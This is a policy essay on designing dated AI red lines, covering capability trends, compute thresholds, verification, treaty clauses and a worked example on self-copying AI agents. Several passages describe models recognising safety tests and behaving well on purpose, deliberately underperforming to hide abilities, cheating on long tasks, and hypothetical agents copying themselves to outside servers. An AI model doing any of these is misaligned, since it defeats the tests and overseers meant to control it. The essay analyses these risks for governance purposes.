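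*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. Each model had eight AI research problems and up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip for each attempt. The model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. This agent was the same for every model. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions. A model counted as twice as efficient as the best expert on a problem if it reached the same score with half the computing, such as 10 hours instead of 20.

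The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. Efficiency had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 and every 14 months before that. But when Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only the final results, the models' scores relative to the experts had doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

### What a doubling time means for a deadline

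If T is the time until the deadline and d is the doubling time, then

growth factor = 2^(T/d)

| Doubling time | Growth over 24 months | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 256 times | About 1 million times |
| 6 months | 16 times | 1,024 times |
| 12 months | 4 times | 32 times |

Even at the slowest of these rates, officials who review a rule every five years would find the measure 32 times as high as at the previous review. The figure of a million is a reason to distrust long extrapolations and should not be read as a forecast.

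If METR's doubling time of 129 days holds, time horizons will grow about 50-fold in two years, with a confidence interval of 25-fold to 130-fold. The *TasteVal* results are even less certain. Their three-month doubling time implies a 256-fold improvement over the same period, but the interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months gives a range from 28-fold to nearly 18,000-fold. The slower trend in final results gives only a threefold improvement, so campaigners and sceptics could cite the same experiment for very different growth rates.

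Trends can also change suddenly. Someone who extrapolated from the 14-month doubling time in early December 2025 would have expected efficiency to rise by a little over half in the next nine months. The new trend implies that it rose about eightfold. That trend is only about nine months old, so using it to predict the next two years is risky.

Growth in AI capability could slow down. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI system to classify 540 of the models' submissions, and it classified none as having a component new to the research literature. The models had improved at tuning and combining known methods, and they may run out of easy gains. Growth could also speed up if AI does more of the research. Suppose a measure doubles every six months in the first year of a two-year mandate and every three months in the second. It would grow 4-fold and then 16-fold, or 64-fold in total, instead of the 16-fold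 that negotiators would have expected from the initial rate.

Forecasters who follow the field closely have underestimated how much AI capability changes. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon, then about five hours, would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for a newer model, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative.

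### Growth in a measure is not growth in risk

A 16-fold longer time horizon doesn't make a model 16 times as dangerous. A model that can do every step of making a weapon except one may add little risk until it can do that step too, and then the risk may jump while the time horizon barely changes. Risk can also rise even if the best models don't improve, because cheaper versions reach more people.

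Benchmarks also tend to use tasks with a clear measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, though four problems were too few to rule out chance. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times Google's.

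This is a good argument against using a benchmark to forecast performance in everyday work. It is less reassuring about dangerous tasks where, as in a benchmark, success is easy to check. An AI agent trying to break into a server gets clear feedback on whether it succeeded, so hacking may improve as quickly as coding has. Trying to persuade a suspicious official over several months gives much slower and vaguer feedback.

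### How legal definitions age

Lawmakers often use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, to decide which models a rule covers. A developer can estimate this number before training starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic also calls for mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold.

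A compute threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to train models with less compute. In 2024, researchers at the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years. A model with that ability would then be well below California's threshold and just above the European one, and eight months later it would be below both.

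Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, makes this worse. The new model can gain much of the stronger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's legislature accounted for this in the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

Developers can also improve a model's performance without further training. Jaffe and Sherburn ran the same Claude model at several settings and found that it used experiments more efficiently when it did more reasoning. Its training compute was the same each time, so a legal threshold based on training compute would miss the difference.

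Abilities also spread quickly beyond the companies that had them first. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays as small as it is now, a cyber ability that only a few companies have at the start of a two-year negotiating mandate will be freely available long before the mandate ends.

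A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models, because ordinary models pass it as computing gets cheaper. The AI Act partly addresses both problems by letting the European Commission change the threshold without a new law. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can similarly change the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers.

Bans on particular uses go out of date much more slowly. A rule that people must control the decision to launch nuclear weapons means the same thing however capable the models become, and it contains no number that needs updating. It may become harder to enforce if commanders come to rely on AI advice.

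### Why capability thresholds are hard to verify

If-then commitments depend on accurate tests, but researchers can currently estimate the rate of progress more reliably than a particular model's capability. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent under different assumptions. But a systematic error in the human completion times could make a model's estimated horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. With a doubling time of 129 days, that error equals about five months of progress, so a safeguard that a company must adopt at a 40-hour horizon could start about five months too early or too late.

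Testing is hardest for the most capable models. The 12-hour estimate that led Cotra to call the January forecast too conservative had a wide confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Cheating is also a problem, and Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of apparent successes illegitimate.

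Many newer models can also tell when they are being tested, according to OpenAI. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) explains that such a model may give the answers its testers expect instead of behaving as it would in ordinary use. This is a problem for a red line on behaviour, such as a ban on deceiving users, because a model could obey the rule only during tests.

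A model could also hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. If the testers have ruled out cheating, success is therefore stronger evidence that a model has an ability than failure is that it lacks one, because a model can't easily fake an ability. When a company finds no sign of a dangerous ability, the model may be safe, or it may have recognised the test and hidden the ability.

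Testers can look for clues in the model's actions and written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

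### Who decides that a company has crossed a threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches it when its models' overall abilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In its filing for a stock-market listing in late 2026, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

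Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed the twofold threshold. She relies on a METR study, which she didn't work on, that found progress at Anthropic had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. The study's central estimate supports her reading, but Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that its margin of error runs from about 1.3 to 3 times. That range extends well below and above two, so the estimate alone can't settle the dispute. People can also disagree about which earlier period to compare with and how much of the acceleration AI caused.

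Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's reading. METR had also tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, but METR (2026) states that this work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies, so Anthropic still decides whether it has crossed those thresholds.

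### Which mistake is worse?

Setting a date too late is the worst mistake when nobody can undo the harm. If a developer publishes a model that can help make a biological weapon, a later agreement won't make it possible to recall every copy. An imprecise rule that starts early, even one that also restricts some harmless models, is better here than a precise rule that starts two years later.

For software that screens job applicants, setting a deadline before regulators and companies have the tools to measure compliance may be worse than waiting. Regulators can usually order a company to fix such software later, but a duty that nobody knows how to meet is likely to be postponed, as happened in the European Union. Amodei argues that AI laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have imposed pointless requirements and missed the most important risks. He had an interest in waiting, because those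 laws would have regulated the company he heads. But he now wants binding rules and worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology.

A threshold that nobody can verify is most harmful when the company that must pay for the safeguards also decides whether it needs them. Governments may delay setting a date because they believe the threshold already protects them, while the company can keep saying it hasn't reached the threshold. In that case, even an arbitrary date would be better, because the company can't dispute that the date has arrived.

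## How to design time-bound AI red lines

A red line can take effect on a fixed date or when a model reaches a capability threshold, whichever comes first. Using both helps because a date alone may come long after the danger it was meant to prevent, and a company can argue for months about whether its model has reached a threshold. Negotiators also have to settle who runs the tests, what happens if talks fail and how to update the rule. Most of the available clauses would fit a treaty, a national law or an agreement between companies, and all of them have drawbacks.

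### When the duty begins

> Developers must have the safeguards in place by 1 January 2028, or within 30 days of any model reaching the threshold, whichever is sooner.

The date limits how long a company can put off its safeguards by disputing a test. The threshold guards against AI improving faster than negotiators expect. In early 2026, it improved faster than even specialist forecasters had expected.

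The duty should start for every company once any company's model reaches the threshold. If only that company had to act, it would pay for safeguards while its rivals didn't, and would have a reason to test badly. With a shared duty, an honest company doesn't fall behind by reporting its result.

Developers must have safeguards on 1 January 2028 even if no model is close to being dangerous, and they can fairly object that this punishes them for slow progress. But the alternative is to trust a test that may miss the danger, so the early date makes sense where the safeguard is a small burden compared with the harm. For more burdensome safeguards, negotiators could choose a later date and keep the threshold.

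> Each developer must give the independent checker access to its models within 90 days.

Dates work best for steps the promiser controls, as the US testing framework and most of Anthropic's roadmap suggest. An accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 will soon add evidence. It had no dates at first and still carries no penalties, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The companies and the government's AI task force added dates on 3 December. The six companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

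They have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. By the end of January they are to write internal control standards and create independent boards to review whether they are keeping the accord. All of this is within their power, so they will probably do most of it on time.

Deadlines can also lead companies to take easy steps instead of useful ones. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) points out that the companies and the task force have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls must monitor. A company could therefore hire its auditor on time before anyone has decided what the auditor should look for. Near deadlines help more when they follow the order in which the work needs to be done, and here the definition should have come first.

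### What happens when a date passes

> If the parties have not adopted a test by 1 November 2027, every large model must have the full safeguards until they do.

This default gives developers a reason to help finish the test. The American land-disposal bans of 1984 put similar pressure on waste companies, but opponents of new rules in Geneva faced no such pressure. The drawback is that harmless models would carry safeguards they don't need.

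The EU's experience gives good reason to doubt any default, since lawmakers cancelled theirs when regulators and companies weren't ready. A narrower default, covering a few large developers and safeguards they already know how to build, would give fewer people a reason to cancel it. Requiring a two-thirds vote to suspend it would also help. But a default in a treaty can't help if the talks fail to produce the treaty. To prepare for that, governments have to put the default in their own laws beforehand or agree to sign without the governments that refuse.

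> A party may extend a date once, by up to six months, if it publishes its reasons and a completion plan, and keeps interim safeguards in force.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention that missed their deadlines accepted planned completion dates and closer supervision, and eventually finished destroying their weapons. An extension clause is worth including because governments that badly want more time will change the law anyway, and the clause at least requires them to explain why and limits the risk in the meantime. The drawback is that people may treat the deadline as soft, and in bargaining an easy extension removes the pressure to settle. The clause should cover only the technical duties, because extending the deadline for the prohibition itself would only allow more time to do what it bans.

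### Who checks

> An independent institute tests each covered model and publishes the result within 14 days as "passed", "failed" or "could not be tested".

A public register of these results would prevent missed commitments from quietly disappearing, as many missed corporate emissions targets did. The register would need the third category for inconclusive tests, which would otherwise tend to be counted as passes.

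*The AI Regulator's Dilemma* separates a developer's decision to join an agreement from its decision to obey it. Larger fines and better detection both deter cheating, but larger fines may also discourage developers from joining, while better detection does not.

Suppose a company would gain 10 by cheating, the fine is 40 and the checker catches one cheat in five. The expected fine is 8, so the company cheats. Doubling the fine to 80 raises the expected fine to 16, which is enough to deter it. But if an honest company has a 5 percent chance of a wrongful fine, its expected loss doubles too, from 2 to 4. Catching two cheats in five would also raise the expected fine to 16, and the honest company would still expect to lose only 2.

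Companies and governments will resist verification because an inspector with enough access to find violations can also see trade secrets and military work. The nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s ran into this problem. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and on-site inspections would have created opportunities for spying. The two sides disagreed about how many inspections to allow, and War on the Rocks argues that their numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

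AI negotiators may be tempted to do the same with activity inside data centres. They can already monitor some of the computing used for training, because data centres and their power supplies are hard to hide. But Just Security reports that there is no credible way to verify claims about capabilities and safety. That is a good reason to require safeguards even when a test finds nothing.

The checker also has to be independent of the companies it checks. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, who may want to be hired again. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate in September to make audits mandatory and independent. Governments could assign auditors and pay them from a levy on all developers, so that no company could replace an auditor that gave it a bad result.

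### Keeping the rule up to date

> The parties review the test and thresholds every six months, and within 14 days of a serious incident.

At their recent pace, METR's time horizons would grow about 2.7-fold between scheduled reviews. Reviews after incidents serve another purpose, which is to reach governments when they are more willing to act. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis.

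Governments can write bad rules in a crisis, so anything they adopt at an emergency meeting could lapse after six months unless the next scheduled review confirms it. Frequent reviews can also discourage investment. In Harstad's model, countries invest too little when they expect to renegotiate soon. Reviews should therefore update the test and thresholds without reopening each party's duties.

> Two thirds of the parties may tighten the numbers and tests in the annex. Changes bind every party after 60 days, without new ratification.

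This is a faster version of the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure. AI rules need something like it because they often rely on a proxy for what lawmakers care about, such as using training compute to measure danger. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls it "governance misspecification" when a rule relies on such a proxy and the proxy doesn't work.

National parliaments would lose some control if others could rewrite the treaty, and many would refuse to approve it. They might accept a treaty that keeps the prohibition in the main text and allows others to change only the technical details in the annex. A new prohibition would still need ratification, so if a dangerous ability that nobody foresaw fell outside the existing prohibition, adding it would take years.

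> Every party must meet the same minimum. A party may do more, and may later return to the minimum.

In Gallier and Sturm's experiments, people contributed cautiously at first when they couldn't reduce their contributions later. Alt and colleagues got better results by adding an enforced minimum for everyone. A common minimum helps because a party that does extra work this year doesn't raise its own minimum for next year. The parties can still raise the common minimum together.

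Companies could drop good safeguards above the floor whenever these became inconvenient, but a rule against dropping them may stop companies from trying them in the first place. Any essential safeguard should therefore be part of the floor. A low floor can also become the most anyone is allowed to demand. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, an American bill, try to prevent this by letting individual states go further. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling".

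### Voting without a veto

> If the parties cannot reach consensus in ten days, two thirds of them may adopt the text.

In a group of thirty governments, eleven would have to object to block a decision, whereas one was enough in Geneva. An outvoted government may leave, though, and the agreement would lose much of its value without the United States or China. Giving both a veto would keep them in, but either could then block any decision.

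Majority voting can't make a reluctant government join an agreement, but it does stop that government from weakening a text it has no intention of joining. A long withdrawal period would help with governments that join and then change their minds. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol just before its limits came due, so a government that withdraws from an AI agreement should stay bound by any duty that began before it gave notice.

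As another form of pressure, the scientists at IDAIS proposed giving countries access to global markets only if an international audit found that their AI rules met the agreed standard. This resembles the trade measures in the ozone treaty, but it would be harder to use against a country that makes the AI systems other countries want to buy.

### What existing proposals say about time

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* wanted an agreement by the end of 2026. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* discusses two main problems, which are defining the lines precisely and proving that systems stay within them. To define the lines, it suggests describing clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. It puts the burden of proving that systems stay within the lines on developers.

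The essay concedes that developers probably can't provide that proof for many current language models. It argues that regulators should set the requirement anyway, as they do for nuclear plants, because the public's need for safety doesn't depend on what developers can achieve. If governments had met the campaign's deadline with this standard in force, many companies could not have lawfully deployed their existing models. That may be the right policy, but it demands much more than an agreement on a list of prohibitions.

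The word "immediately" conveys urgency but doesn't set a deadline. IDAIS's 2024 statement called on governments to register large models and training runs "immediately". *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), issued in September 2026 by sponsors from New York, California and Illinois, used the same word. It asked AI companies to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

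*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) relies on a computing threshold instead. Developers that exceeded it would face audits of their models, security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause work that posed unacceptable risks.

On whether the leading powers would join, law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that others could verify, report on and independently audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. If they are right, a shared date could serve as a focal point for the two governments.

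Three bills in the US Congress are more specific. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Main rule | Who tests |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Models must meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside companies |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before release | Independent organisations |
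| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. Hashim calls the wait the bill's biggest problem. If METR's recent trend continued, time horizons would grow about 19-fold over those 18 months. The regulator does need time to hire evaluators and write standards, and the EU ran into problems when duties came before standards. But Congress could phase in the requirements, starting with registration and access for evaluators after a few months and adding the full standards later.

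Other proposals have shorter deadlines. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme and would impose fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A recommendation to Congress on permanent oversight would be due within 360 days, and it could include licensing or a new agency, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. Both deadlines would run from the day the bill became law. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have government agencies publish hazard levels for loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks within six months. Agencies might miss these deadlines, as they have missed over half of those Congress sets. But an agency that finished a 90-day task three months late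 would still be done a year before most of the SAFE AI Act would begin.

An unusual provision in the SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. If such limits worked, every other deadline would be easier to set, because capabilities would change less before it arrived.

### A worked example: AI systems that copy themselves

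Under the first IDAIS red line, an AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself without a person's explicit approval and help. This is very broad as a legal rule. Copying a model partly involves moving files and starting a program, so a capable coding agent may be *able* to do it whenever it can access its own weights. Self-improvement also needs to be defined. A narrower rule could cover only copying, prohibiting the act and requiring safeguards once a system is able to do it.

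**The prohibition.** Developers and operators must prevent their AI systems from copying themselves without authorisation, even if a user asks for it. A system copies itself without authorisation when it causes its own weights, or those of a similarly capable model it has made, to run on a computer that its operator has not approved for the purpose.

An engineer who tells an agent to install another copy of itself on the company's servers has authorised that copy. An agent that rents an outside server and starts a copy there has crossed the line, even if it was told to keep a task running no matter what. The hardest cases are in between, such as when an agent starts fifty more sessions of the same model through its operator's ordinary account. The weights don't move, so the draft allows this if the operator has capped the number of sessions and can stop them all.

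To test the model, the checker builds an imitation of a company network on machines with no physical connection to the internet, since AI agents have broken out of less isolated tests. In each of 20 runs, the checker tells the model to copy itself. The model reaches the threshold if it completes the whole process, from getting the weights and computing power to keeping the copy running, in at least two runs. In another 200 runs, the model does ordinary work while having opportunities to copy itself, and a single unauthorised copy counts as a failure.

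As safeguards, developers keep weights where AI agents can't read them, require two people to approve any transfer, and maintain a way to shut down every running copy.

In this design, several national AI safety institutes share the work of checking compliance, and no institute tests a company from its own country without another institute taking part. A levy on developers funds the checks.

Suppose thirty governments want this rule. Before opening talks, each passes a short law containing the prohibition, the threshold and the safeguards.

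| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2027 | Talks open. The prohibition and the threshold trigger are already in force under national laws |
| 1 September 2027 | Developers have registered large models and given the checker access |
| 1 November 2027 | The checker publishes the test |
| 31 December 2027 | Deadline for agreeing on a treaty |
| 1 January 2028 | Safeguards are due for all large models, with or without a treaty |
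| 1 July 2028 | First six-month review |

The default is in the national laws, so it doesn't depend on the talks succeeding. Getting thirty parliaments to act first would be difficult, so a smaller group might have to begin.

#### If the capability arrives early

Suppose that in August 2027 a developer discovers that one of its agents copied itself to an outside server during training. The official test doesn't exist yet, but the laws count a real incident as proof that a model has reached the threshold. That developer has to apply the safeguards before using the model again, and all other developers have 30 days to apply them. The governments meet within two weeks. A rule with only a date would not have required safeguards for another four months.

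The developer might still hide the incident, so the laws would need penalties for failing to report it and protection for employees who do. The draft also handles open-weight models badly, because if the developer had already published the model's weights, safeguards on its own computers would come too late. Governments could forbid developers from publishing a large model's weights until it has been through the test, though this would hurt researchers and small firms.

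#### If the talks stall

In December, one of the thirty governments demands that companies test their own models. Under a consensus rule, the others might give in to avoid ending the talks without a treaty. Under this design, twenty votes are enough to adopt a treaty with outside testing. If the supporters can't get twenty votes, the safeguards still take effect on 1 January under the national laws, so the objecting government gains little by waiting.

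A government can still repeal its own law. The other governments could then bar its companies from selling in their markets unless they met the standard. That would matter to a company with many customers there, but it wouldn't affect a military laboratory. If several governments began to waver, the extension clause would give them six more months for the treaty while keeping the prohibition and interim safeguards in place.

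#### If the test proves unreliable

In March 2028, a model that passed its test tries to copy itself in ordinary use. Its written reasoning shows that it had recognised the test and behaved well on purpose, which some newer models can do.

Even if a model behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, 200 clean runs don't rule out self-copying. A model that copies itself in 1.5 percent of runs has about a 5 percent chance of getting through all 200 without doing so. Repeating the test may not help much, because the model may recognise every test for the same reason. If four tests each had an independent 50 percent chance of missing the danger, they would all miss it about 6 percent of the time, but if they share the same flaw, the fourth adds almost nothing to the first.

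The checker changes the model's entry on the register to "could not be tested", and the governments hold an emergency review. Meanwhile the safeguards stay on, because the date has passed and they no longer depend on a test result. This is the main advantage of having a date as well as a threshold. The disadvantage is that developers of harmless models have to keep expensive safeguards until somebody invents a better test. A developer that thinks a result is wrong can ask a second institute to repeat the test, but it can't drop the safeguards while it waits.

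### The argument against setting dates

Some critics oppose setting any deadline because it can produce a rushed or empty agreement. The Geneva conference and the research on drug reviews both support this concern. A government that has promised an agreement by December will be tempted to sign whatever text is available and call it a success.

They also worry that dates lock in rules before anyone knows how to apply them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a proposed framework for American AI law. Many of the framework's obligations depend on work that nobody has done. Its severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, for example, rely on methods that don't exist yet. A date wouldn't create those methods, and companies might comply by using a poor substitute that then becomes the standard.

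The critics are right about dates for technical duties that have no fallback and no way to revise them. They are less convincing about simple prohibitions, because governments don't need a finished test to forbid a company from letting its AI agents copy themselves onto other people's computers. Talks without a firm deadline can also produce very little, as more than a decade of discussion about autonomous weapons shows. Governments can set deadlines for developing the missing methods too, if they pay for the work and decide in advance what developers must do if it is late.

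The critics have a stronger case on uses such as job-screening software, where regulators can usually correct a mistake later.

### The argument for a halt first

Others think dated red lines are far too modest. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues this in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* He proposes a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, ban large-scale training and restrict some research, to give scientists time to learn how to build AI safely. Enforcement could include sanctions and even the destruction of infrastructure.

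The reasoning is that nobody knows which model will be the first that is too capable to control, so any threshold is a guess, and a test may reveal the danger only once the dangerous model exists. Safeguards like those in the self-copying example depend on people being able to contain the model, which MIRI's researchers doubt. A halt would also remove the problem of rapid change, because the most capable models would be about the same when the deadline arrived as when governments set it.

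A halt also has serious problems. Scher acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell dangerous AI work from harmless work. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes many of its numerical thresholds as best guesses. So choosing a number would still be difficult under a halt, although a very low limit would leave more room for error. A halt would also need the United States and China to take part, and the American government recently refused even a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons.

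A red-line agreement could make a halt easier to adopt later, because both would use many of the same measures, including registration, access for inspectors and monitoring of data centres. Supporters of a halt may reply that a weak agreement would make the public feel safe and use up the political will for a stronger one. Which side is right depends mostly on how likely the safeguards are to hold against a model that is trying to get around them. A dated red line would provide real protection on terms governments might accept if the safeguards usually held. If they usually failed, the self-copying rule would still limit careless companies and today's models, but it would not stop the systems that MIRI fears most.
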